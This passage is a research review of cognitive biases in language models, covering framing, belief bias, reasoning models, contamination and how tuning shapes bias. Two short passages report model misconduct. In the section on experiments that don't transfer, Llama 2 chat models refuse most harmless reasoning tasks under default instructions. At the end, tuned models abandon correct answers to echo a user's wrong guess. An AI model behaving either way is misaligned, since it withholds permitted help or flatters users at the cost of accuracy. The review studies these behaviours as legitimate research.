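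In Ge and colleagues' study, the choices of three leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a payoff maximizer. For four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5), the correlations were below 0.5. For people, the correlation was 0.14, but the researchers had chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from maximizing. The reasoning models were also almost unaffected by the order of the options or by the change from gains to losses. The conversational models were sensitive to both, and by the study's measure they were more sensitive to framing than people were.

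That last comparison is much less reliable than the rest. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so the two versions of a pair don't describe the same choice. The frame consistency score would also be high for people who took the certain gain but gambled to avoid the certain loss, as it would be for the students in the disease problem. A group that split evenly between the options under both wordings would get a perfect score.

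Conversely, a model that always picks the first option would score zero if each order counts separately, as the definition implies. With the first option as the reference, $p(\text{gain}) = 1$ and $p(\text{loss}) = 1$, so the difference is $|1 - (1 - 1)| = 1$, and it is also 1 with the second option as the reference. The conversational models' low scores may therefore come partly from their preference for a position in the list. The study is good evidence that reasoning models calculate average payoffs and stick to the result, but it doesn't show how they would respond to two wordings of the disease problem.

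The reasoning models' advantage also depended on how easy the calculation was. When the prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option instead of stating the odds, the leading reasoning models moved only moderately away from maximizing, but most of the smaller open ones moved far away from it.

### Training or working

Ge and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared pairs of open models from the same family and of the same size, which rules out size as the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematics version behaved like a payoff maximizer. The ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way.

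The researchers also tested the Olmo models after each stage of their later training. The difference was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The stages after that, which reward preferred or correct answers, had no consistent effect on it.

However, the reasoning versions have different training and write more before they answer, so these pairs don't show which of the two matters. The Olmo pair suggests that training isn't the whole explanation. According to Ge and colleagues' appendix, its developers built the conversational version from an early version of the reasoning one. The conversational model had therefore received some reasoning training, but it still didn't behave like a payoff maximizer. It may have lost the skill in later training, or kept it but not used it because it answered without working through the problem.

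Asking for an explanation doesn't separate these possibilities either. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to maximizing, but asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and explain afterward, too late for the explanation to affect the choice.

### More reasoning on questions of judgment

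Kraishan tested the prediction more directly by varying how much a model could reason. The study gave seven models from four families 30 short business scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' battery, five for each of six biases, in 12,350 calls. Most of the scenarios had no right answer that could be calculated. Within each family, Kraishan compared answers with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were each tested with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning can't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 or the thinking version of Qwen3, so Kraishan compared each with a related model that answers directly.

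Reasoning didn't reduce the bias in any model family. The average size of the shift caused by the biasing feature was 0.299 of the scale for GPT-5.1 with reasoning and 0.243 without it. It was 0.275 against 0.249 for DeepSeek and 0.301 against 0.287 for Qwen. Across all four families, reasoning raised the average by 0.031 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The increase could easily be chance, but even at the favorable end of the interval, reasoning would have removed only about 4% of the bias.

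Kraishan also set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on the reasoning. The software recorded how many tokens the models actually used:

| Model | Reasoning off | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not possible | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | not possible | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

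The limits barely changed how much most models reasoned. GPT-5.1 wrote the same short chain at every setting, and the other two companies' open models often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the tokens used, and found no model in which bias reliably fell as reasoning grew. Claude's result is the clearest because its reasoning ranged from none to several hundred tokens while its parameters stayed the same. These results don't show what would happen if a model reasoned for tens of thousands of tokens, though these models could have written more than they did.

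### A reversed framing effect?

Kraishan also reports the direction of each bias. A positive score means the models shifted in the same direction as people. The p-values below account for the study having tested six biases.

| Bias | Average score | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | 0.037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
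| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing plan) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation bias (favoring evidence for an existing view) | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | 0.256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | 0.256 |

Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion were negative in all seven models, but only the framing result is statistically reliable. With five scenarios per bias, one unusual scenario can change an average substantially.

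The framing reversal would be very strange if it is real. The scenarios use attribute framing and a 7-point scale, on which −0.336 is a shift of 2 points, so the models would be rating a supplier about 2 points higher when the prompt mentions its late deliveries than when it mentions its punctual ones. Malberg and colleagues found the opposite with items from the same set, and Zhang and colleagues found that newer models give less favorable advice under loss wording.

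The negative framing score may simply be a sign error. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, whereas Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer. Both then multiply the difference by a factor $k$, which sets the sign, and Kraishan describes using the $k$ values supplied with the benchmark. If Kraishan didn't reverse these values to match the new order of subtraction, the score of −0.336 has the wrong sign and indicates a normal framing effect, about the same size as in 2024 models. The same problem could affect other negative scores in the table.

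The formulas don't prove that this happened, since Kraishan could have adjusted the factor without mentioning it. The average ratings under each wording would settle the question. Until someone checks them, the reversal is poor evidence that newer models have overcorrected for a human bias. The finding that reasoning doesn't help is more reliable, because it depends on the size of the shifts, not their direction.

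### Strict logic and ordinary meaning

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably remove belief bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that asked models to examine each premise and ignore whether the statements were realistic. Their chains of thought often reached the believable answer anyway. In one example, the reasoning looked logical but relied on the fact that birds are obviously not cows, which has no bearing on whether the conclusion follows.

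Poddar and colleagues also tried a step-by-step prompt on their 14 models and found no consistent benefit across them. But the same prompt told the models to respond with exactly one word, so models without a separate reasoning phase may have written no steps. This makes it a weak test of chain of thought.

Models trained to reason do much better on plain syllogisms, and the strongest show almost no belief bias on them. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested whether the same strict adherence to formal logic causes trouble when it differs from ordinary usage. They wrote 200 short arguments in ten patterns and asked four reasoning models and three conversational ones whether each conclusion followed.

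One of their arguments starts from the premise that 2 + 2 does not equal 5 and concludes that if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. Most people would reject this, since arithmetic has nothing to do with the car. But the argument is valid in classical logic, where "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The premise is that A is false, so the conditional is true whether or not B is true.

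The reasoning models rejected arguments of this pattern only 1.3% of the time, compared with 40% for the conversational models using a chain of thought. One reasoning model, a version of Qwen3, rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P or Q", derived it from the premise "not P", and labeled the argument valid. The proof is correct in classical logic, but it doesn't address whether an English speaker would mean the same thing by "if".

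People also draw some inferences that standard logics of permission don't support. From "you may have cake or fruit", they infer that they may have cake, but in these logics the statement would be true even if only fruit were allowed. The reasoning models accepted such inferences 36% of the time, and the conversational models with a chain of thought accepted them 80% of the time. An office assistant that rejected them might tell an employee who is allowed to take "a taxi or a train" that the rule doesn't necessarily allow taxis.

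Ozeki and colleagues call this tendency formalist bias. Their score uses only the arguments on which the two standards disagree. It is the share of answers that match formal logic minus the share that match ordinary usage, so it runs from −1 to +1. The researchers measured it with a neutral question, and again after telling the models which standard to use:

| Model | Neutral question | Told to use ordinary meaning | Told to use formal logic |
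|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | +0.62 | −0.04 | +0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | +0.45 | −0.52 | +0.99 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | +0.95 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think (reasoning) | +0.36 | −0.50 | +0.86 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | +0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

Whether this is a bias depends on the standard used. The reasoning models are right by classical logic, and their tendency to accept an absurd conclusion about a blue car also protects them from belief bias on syllogisms, where a valid argument can have an absurd conclusion too. But the same tendency leads to systematic errors if the standard is what people mean by "if" and "or".

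Asking neutrally whether one statement "follows from" another doesn't settle which norm applies. Some of the ordinary-usage labels are also debatable, such as the one for the inference from "it might be raining" to "it might not be raining". Linguists usually treat the second statement as something the speaker suggests, not something that follows from the words, so a careful person could reasonably answer no. The researchers based the labels on the logic and linguistics literature and have not yet checked them against the judgments of many ordinary speakers.

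The results with instructions are more informative because the prompt states which norm to apply. The two Qwen models follow instructions almost equally well, as do the two Olmo models. The models in each pair differ mainly in how they interpret a neutral question, so reasoning training seems to have changed their default interpretation more than their ability to follow ordinary meaning. Both versions of GPT-OSS, however, gave the formal answer about half the time even when told to judge as people naturally would. This is closer to a bias than to a default interpretation, and a user can't remove it just by asking.

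### Does the kind of question explain the results?

The results might conflict because reasoning helps when a calculation or proof settles the answer, but not when the answer depends on judgment. Reasoning models do well on trick questions and average payoffs, which can be worked out, but reasoning made no difference in Kraishan's business scenarios, which mostly can't be. Bini and colleagues found a similar divide in older models, with larger ones more rational about beliefs but not about preferences.

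Zhang and colleagues' advice study partly tests this account. Most of its scenarios have no single right answer, so reasoning models should have no advantage if the account is right. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, and Qwen3-VL-235B also wrote out its reasoning. In 29.2% of cases on average, the three changed their recommendation when the wording changed, the same rate as GPT-4.1-mini, a small conversational model. This fits the prediction only loosely, because the study didn't match the models in pairs or vary their reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice much less often on the smaller conversational set.

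The advice results also show that a simple calculation isn't always enough to remove the framing effect. Any of these models can work out that a 40% chance of failure is a 60% chance of success. If they did so and relied only on the result, the wording wouldn't matter, however hard the decision was. But after doing the arithmetic correctly, a model still has to judge whether 60% is good enough to recommend putting savings into a friend's startup, and the number it read first may influence that judgment.

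Reasoning before answering should work well on syllogisms, since each has a provable answer. As expected, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no belief bias in Poddar and colleagues' test. The thinking version of Qwen3-Next 80B had a far larger reported belief-bias gap than the ordinary version, but most of that difference comes from the test's uneven groups.

The thinking version was less accurate (72.7% against 79.4%), which is still a problem for the account. It rejected nearly every invalid argument but also more than half of the valid ones. The scoring might explain this. The software counted ties among a model's sampled answers as "invalid", so a model that ran out of space before answering could appear to reject the argument. If that isn't the cause, reasoning made this model worse at problems with a logically correct answer.

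Results from *DERELAB*, which tests whether models give up a conclusion when new evidence defeats it, are similarly split. A formal rule determines the correct answer to every problem. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when new evidence supported its earlier answer than when it contradicted it. With reasoning, the difference fell to 1 point. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a 67-point difference on the same problems. In 95% of cases it correctly identified that contrary evidence weakened the conclusion, yet it correctly changed its answer in only 20%. It had no difference in accuracy on problems about categories and their members.

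The Wason puzzles are another exception. They have provable answers, but Abe and colleagues found that even strong reasoning models did much worse on arbitrary rules than on familiar ones. Reasoning can therefore remove a bias when the answer is provable, but only if the model finds the proof and bases its final answer on it.

The other half of the account, that reasoning doesn't help with judgment, rests mainly on Kraishan's 30 scenarios. A more direct test would run one model with and without reasoning on the disease problem, which has no right answer, and on Knipper and colleagues' problem about two surgeons, which has one. If the account is right, reasoning should shrink the framing effect much more on the surgeon problem.

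## Why studies of the same bias disagree

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict each other about framing. Chandramouli and Gernand found that loss wording made six models that answered directly more willing to gamble, as it does people. Kraishan reported a reversed framing effect in all seven models tested, including those that answered directly. The results differ partly because the same name was used for different tests, and probably partly because of a scoring mistake. Other studies disagree for less obvious reasons, such as differences in the number of scenarios, the models' familiarity with the test and the layout of the prompt.

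### One name for different tests

Chandramouli and Gernand asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Kraishan asked models to rate something on a 7-point scale after reading a percentage worded positively or negatively. A model could show the usual framing effect on one test and not the other, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

The real conflict is between Malberg and colleagues, who wrote the rating items and found an average framing score of +0.41, and Kraishan, who found −0.336. Kraishan mentions three differences that might explain this: averaging ten answers to each prompt instead of taking one, using only five framing items, and testing newer models. None explains it well. Averaging makes a score less noisy but doesn't tend to reverse its sign. The five items agreed closely, since the published mean and t-statistic imply a standard deviation of about 0.10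 between them. Zhang and colleagues found framing effects in the usual direction in models about as new as Kraishan's.

That leaves the possible sign error in Kraishan's scores as the most likely explanation, although a wrong sign should also have reversed the anchoring result, which was in the human direction. The anchoring result could have kept its direction despite the error if Malberg and colleagues scored anchoring by each answer's distance from the anchor, which their general formula allows. Kraishan's formula omits this distance and only subtracts one mean from the other, so it would give a positive score whenever the anchors pulled answers upward.

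Studies also use "framing effect" to mean different things. *FramingQA* introduces it as Tversky and Kahneman did, as a difference in response to logically equivalent options, but its benchmark tests whether an answer suggested in the question influences the model. Each question also has a negated form, which changes the correct answer but not the suggested one.

Studies can also disagree because they score the same test differently. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) rebuilds the ten problems in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper and checks whether a model's preferences reverse in the same direction as the students', without requiring the same percentages. If a reversal means that the majority switches sides, a model whose safe choices fell from 52% to 48% would pass. GPT-4o would fail on Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, where its safe choices fell much further, from 100% to 59%, but were still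 the majority.

### Many calls, few scenarios

Kraishan's framing result comes from about 1,700 answers but only five scenarios, and a short calculation shows how little the extra answers help.

Suppose a model's true framing gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of $\tau$. A researcher tests $m$ scenarios, with $r$ runs of each under each wording. If the model picks the safe option about half the time, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

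$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 0.5/r}{m}}$$

More runs shrink only the $0.5/r$ term. The table shows the result when $\tau$ is 20 percentage points.

| Scenarios | Runs per wording of each scenario | Total calls | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 13.4 | ±37 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.0 | ±25 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 8.9 | ±25 |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | 2.2 | ±4 |

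With five scenarios, making more than 10,000 calls would barely improve the estimate, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few scenarios. Treating the 10,000 calls as independent would give an interval of ±2 points, which is more than ten times too narrow. Spreading the same calls over 100 scenarios gives a far better estimate.

Testing more models doesn't rule out an effect of item choice if they all answer the same items, because an unusual item can affect every model in the same way. Kraishan argues that a chance choice of items wouldn't give seven models scores with the same sign. All seven models had negative scores for loss aversion, for example, but scores differed so much across the five items (a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a scale from −1 to +1) that the average isn't statistically reliable.

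### Tests that appear in the training data

The training data of any large model almost certainly includes the disease problem, the answers people usually give, and an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent. Researchers call this contamination. It can make a model look more biased than it is, if the model reproduces the usual answers, or less biased, if it reproduces the answer textbooks recommend.

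One way to detect contamination is to see whether the model names the test. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve reasoning tasks to seven models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, in 90% of its replies to the classic version, but never in its replies to a reworded version that people find easier. None of the models named the Wason task, but this is weak evidence that it was new to them, because a model can use what it has learned about a puzzle without naming it.

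Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested models on both classic and easier, reworded versions of three tasks, including the Wason task. The rewording helped most models only on a problem about a medical test, and they generally did better on the classic versions of the other two tasks. Memorization of the classic versions would explain this pattern, but the extra explanation in the reworded versions may also have confused the models.

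Researchers can also alter the numbers. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, GPT-3's framing gap was smaller on average across a range of odds than near the original odds. Memory may not explain all of the drop, because changing the odds can make one program better than the other.

New scenarios can avoid this problem. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) uses new choices between options of equal average value, so the models can't have seen them in training. Its hypothesis is that models acquire the bias from ordinary language, in which case the bias should persist in new scenarios.

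Researchers can replace the familiar classes in a syllogism with nonsense words such as "blargs", as Poddar and colleagues did. *Meaningless is better* (2024) reports that replacing bias-inducing words with meaningless strings improved models' logical reasoning. But this removes two influences at once, because a model has no memory of an argument about blargs and no belief about its conclusion. To separate memory from belief bias, researchers need new syllogisms about real things, like the ones Lampinen and colleagues wrote.

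### When the prompt names the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for contamination more systematically. It varied whether the prompt named the psychology experiment or presented it as a routine task, and whether the scenario was the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure, such as a logistics failure in place of the disease. The framing test used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which gave about 160 answers to each wording in each condition.

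| Prompt | Framing gap, disease scenario | Framing gap, invented scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Routine task | about 0 | about 0 |
| Experiment named | 62 | 79 |
| Experiment named, model described as skeptical and independent-minded | −32 | −46 |

The gap was smaller for the disease problem than for the invented scenario, but it should have been larger if the model were repeating the published percentages for the disease problem. The model may reproduce what it has learned about the results of framing experiments in general when the prompt names one, or it may treat the name as an instruction. Bose suggests testing this by giving an experiment the wrong name but hasn't yet done so.

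These results need replication. Bose is an independent researcher working alone. The framing test has only one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 may reflect those two scenarios. Bose also dropped a planned overall score after seeing the data, but disclosed this and had a sensible reason, since the score hid how much the experiments differed. The zero gaps are also weak evidence, because in the routine version the model chose the sure option nearly every time under both wordings.

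Even so, the results raise a question about Chandramouli and Gernand's large gaps, because their prompt mentions a decision-making study, which puts it somewhere between Bose's two conditions. Rerunning the test without that mention would show how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios read like ordinary requests for advice, so their smaller effect is easier to generalize to everyday use.

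Bose's clearest case of contamination involves a different experiment, Solomon Asch's test of conformity. In Asch's test, a participant says which of three lines matches a reference line after several other people have given the same wrong answer. About a third of people go along with the group. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B went along 46% of the time on the textbook version and 4% on an invented version that used strings of symbols. A study that used only the textbook version would have reported an effect similar in size to the one in people.

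### Phrasing, option order and answer format

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers as much as the bias under study does. Bose describes a 2026 study in which Pagliaro measured eleven biases in eight models and separated random variation between runs from variation between phrasings of the prompt. For most biases, phrasing was the larger source of uncertainty. Many effects were statistically significant when analyzed by individual run but failed a stricter test that compared phrasings.

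Rewording the prompt affects some models more than others. When models could read information cards before choosing, Chandramouli and Gernand found that GPT-4o-mini's gap differed by 35 to 48 points between the original wording and its paraphrases, compared with 12 points or less for four of the other models. A ranking of models based on one phrasing could therefore change considerably with another.

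Shafiei and colleagues distinguish general prompt sensitivity, which makes answers unstable, from framing, which shifts them in a particular direction. Researchers can separate the two by writing several paraphrases of each frame. If answers differ no more between gain and loss wordings than between two paraphrases of the gain wording, there's little reason to attribute the difference to framing.

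Models also have preferences about the answers themselves. In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues tested for preferences for the first option, the last option, common words, and the answer that appears most often in the prompt's examples. They call these cognitive biases, and although none is a framing effect or belief bias, they can distort tests of both. For example, the same model may accept a different share of arguments when asked to answer "yes" or "no" instead of "valid" or "invalid".

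The software that reads the answers can also introduce errors. In Kraishan's study, 7.2% of replies from the version of Qwen3 without reasoning gave a quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number. Kraishan excluded these replies, but a program that kept them might have read "10%" as option 10, which on some of these scales stands for 90%.

### Errors that people don't make

Models can fail a test of human bias for reasons other than bias. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran each of their twelve tasks ten times per model and sorted the wrong answers by whether they matched the usual human mistake. The share of wrong answers that matched ranged from none for Llama 2 70B to 37% for Claude 2. The other errors included bad arithmetic, faulty logic and answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning. On an easier version of the Wason task, for example, Google's Bard gave reasons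 for checking two letters and then named only one. Models also often gave different answers when the same task was repeated.

These were old models, and the tasks didn't include framing or syllogisms. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested newer models and also found only a partial resemblance to people. It used six models as "digital twins", which are supposed to answer as particular people would, and they reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects found in a human sample. None of the three DeepSeek models showed a framing effect, which fits Wang and Zhang's finding that DeepSeek was the model family least affected by wording in their voting problem. The models sometimes did better than people. In a task that rewards always choosing the likelier outcome, every model did so, compared with 30% of people.

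Two studies of the sunk cost effect disagree about the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the digital-twin study, it was one of five models with a reversed effect. Bose found practically no effect under any condition. But Bose's scenarios state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective, so a model has little reason to continue, regardless of what has already been spent. A less one-sided scenario might give a different result.

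An average score can also be close to the human one when none of the individual scores are. Bose measured anchoring with an index that is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. The human benchmark is about 0.49. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. A test with equal numbers of both would produce an average close to the human benchmark, even though the model either ignored the anchor or copied it. Copying may not be a mistake when the anchor is the only information available.

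### Experiments that don't transfer to models

Some psychology experiments depend on features of human participants that models lack. Bose identifies three ways in which they can fail.

One reason studies disagree is persona dominance, in which a description of the model's character determines its answer. Bose tested whether a model, like a person, is more likely to agree to a request from someone who has just done it a favor. The model always agreed when the prompt described it as warm and cooperative, and almost never agreed when the prompt described it as skeptical, with or without the favor. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the description, which left no room for the favor to change the answer. Any framing study that assigns the model a role, such as a cautious doctor, runs the same risk.

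Population collapse occurs when researchers use many runs of one model in an experiment that needs a varied group of people. For example, people tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences, and researchers measure this by comparing each person's guess with the share of the group that actually agrees. Runs of one model mostly agree, so that share is very high, while the model guesses that a modest majority of people would agree. Its guesses were 4 to 19 percentage points too low, which looks like a reversed bias but comes from the lack of variety.

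Refusals can make results hard to compare. In one experiment, the model had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, such as people who preferred paintings by Klee and people who preferred paintings by Kandinsky. When the prompt named the experiment, the model refused 24% of the time without a persona and about 2% of the time with either persona. Comparing favoritism between these conditions is risky because the missing answers might have differed from the rest. Bose's software at first counted the refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognize their curly apostrophes.

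Default settings can greatly affect how often a model refuses to answer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the two smaller Llama 2 models refused most tasks under their standard instructions, which told them to avoid harmful content. Without those instructions, the models answered nearly all of the tasks. The largest Llama 2 model had no such instructions and gave no answer 42% of the time.

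### What a bias claim should report

A trustworthy claim about framing might read like this invented example: "We tested this version of the model in November 2026 at temperature 1, on 40 new scenarios with three paraphrases of each frame. It chose the safe option 71% of the time under gain wording and 52% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points with a 95% interval across scenarios of 11 to 27. Paraphrases of the same frame differed by 6 points on average. The model refused 2% of prompts under each wording."

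Researchers should publish their full prompts so that others can see whether they name the experiment or assign a role. Fixing the main analysis in advance also helps. Chandramouli and Gernand set their 10-point threshold when they had collected only 360 of the 11,519 choices they analyzed, which made it harder to pick a threshold that suited the results.

Studies of belief bias need to report the acceptance rate for each of the four kinds of syllogism, along with the results for syllogisms that use nonsense words. For any bias, the raw averages matter more than a summary score.

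## Where the biases come from

A language model could acquire a bias at several points in its training. It first learns to predict large amounts of human-written text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes choices people made after reading about outcomes described as lives saved or lives lost, and arguments they accepted because the conclusion sounded right. Developers then tune the model on example answers, and often also reward it for answers that human raters prefer. If the people writing or rating the answers are biased, the model could learn their biases.

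A bias could also come from the way a model works. If a model uses some of the same internal machinery to judge both whether a statement is true and whether a conclusion follows from its premises, it could show belief bias even if it had never seen a biased answer. These explanations are compatible. Pretraining could create the shared machinery, for example, and tuning could change how much it influences the answers.

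### Before and after tuning

One way to test the role of tuning is to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with a tuned version of it. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families, all now long out of date. It tested belief bias and two biases in choosing between options, but not framing.

The decoy effect is a change in preference caused by adding an option that nobody has a reason to choose. In one problem, a phone with a quality rating of 40 costs $130 and a phone rated 60 costs $350. The decoy is a third phone, also rated 60, that costs $438. Adding it tends to make people favor the $350 phone.

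The certainty effect is an extra preference for guaranteed outcomes. People usually prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and most people then choose the chance at $4,000. Expected utility theory requires the same preference in both cases. The effect is closely related to risky-choice framing, since prospect theory partly explains both by the extra weight people give to certainty.

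Each bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option when the biasing feature is present, minus the share when it is absent. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the two conditions are arguments about real things and arguments about nonsense words. A positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments | Decoy, cheaper target | Decoy, dearer target |
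|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-002) | instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | instructions and human ratings | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| T5 | none | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
| Flan-T5 | instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
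| Mistral 7B Instruct | instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.24 |

The certainty and belief scores are higher after tuning in all three families, although the rise in certainty from T5 to Flan-T5 isn't statistically significant. The decoy results are mixed.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning creates or amplifies these biases. However, a base model can also score near zero for bias because it can't do the task. In the decoy problems, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was, so a decoy had little chance to shift its choice the way it shifts people's. Within the GPT family, belief-bias scores rose along with accuracy from GPT-3 to davinci-003, as one would expect if a model must understand a problem before it can show a bias on it.

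The researchers also scored the tuned and base models differently. They read the tuned models' written answers, but they compared the probabilities the base models assigned to a fixed set of answers, because base models often replied with more questions.

A further test suggests that the bias can exist before tuning. When the prompt included unrelated example questions to show the answer format, base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low, so misunderstanding the format doesn't explain every base model's low score.

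### Swapping the tuning data

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the tuning data contained the bias or brought out something already in the base model. To separate these explanations, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each was tuned once on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and once on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Biases should be similar between the two models tuned on Flan if the tuning data determines them, and between the two versions of T5 if the base model does.

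They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, to produce 12 models. They then scored every model on 32 biases, including the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' battery. The next table shows the average over seeds for the three biases closest to this subject, along with scores for the developers' own tuned versions of the models. The framing scores are for attribute framing.

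| Base model | Tuning data | Framing | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| OLMo, developers' version | Tulu-2 | 0.35 | −0.13 | −0.32 |
| T5, developers' version (Flan-T5) | Flan | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

In the first four rows, the framing score depends almost entirely on the base model. The lowest OLMo seed score (0.32) is above the highest T5 seed score (0.29). The belief scores also follow the base model, and OLMo's are reversed.

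A model's overall pattern of biases also depends more on its base model than on its tuning data, but both effects are weak. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with different base models were about 12% farther apart on average than models with the same one. For tuning data, the difference was about 4%. They also calculated the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and near 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Most of the variation between models has other causes, including the random seed. For example, one T5 model tuned on Flan scored 0.67 for in-group bias, while the two that differed from it only in seed scored slightly below zero.

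The last row of the table is a problem for the framing result. Flan-T5 scored 0.44, but the researchers' own T5 tuned on Flan scored only 0.11. They had used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples and tuned the model with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Lighter tuning is less likely to override the base model, so the experiment may overstate the role of pretraining. For framing, the change from light to full tuning made about as much difference as the change of base model.

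A check on six models that other groups built from Llama 2 and Mistral partly addresses this objection, because those models were fully tuned. Grouping by base model again worked better (0.096 against 0.014). But with three models per base, there are only ten ways to split the six into equal groups, so even a perfect result could arise by chance one time in ten.

The two base models also differ in size and design, so their influence isn't necessarily due to the text they learned from. Neither showed much belief bias before tuning, with OLMo scoring 0.04 and T5 −0.03 on valid arguments. Itzhak and colleagues therefore propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which tuning brings out. They infer this bias from the pattern of results and don't measure it directly. The base model might instead determine how a model responds to tuning without containing a bias itself.

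### Other biases at different stages

Different biases may have different sources. Pretraining alone seems to be enough to produce anchoring. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, placed an irrelevant number, in a sentence about a slot machine, before each of 100 factual questions. Answers shifted toward the number in both the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning strengthened the effect in Qwen, while in Llama it strengthened the effect of low numbers and weakened that of high ones.

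Models' tendency to follow hints in the prompt seems to come mainly from tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one favored by a cue, such as a user's guess or a misleading example. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched 11 times and the tuned version about 5,950 times. Gemma, Mistral and OLMo-2 models had similarly lopsided counts. The counts don't show how many questions each base model answered correctly without the cue, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

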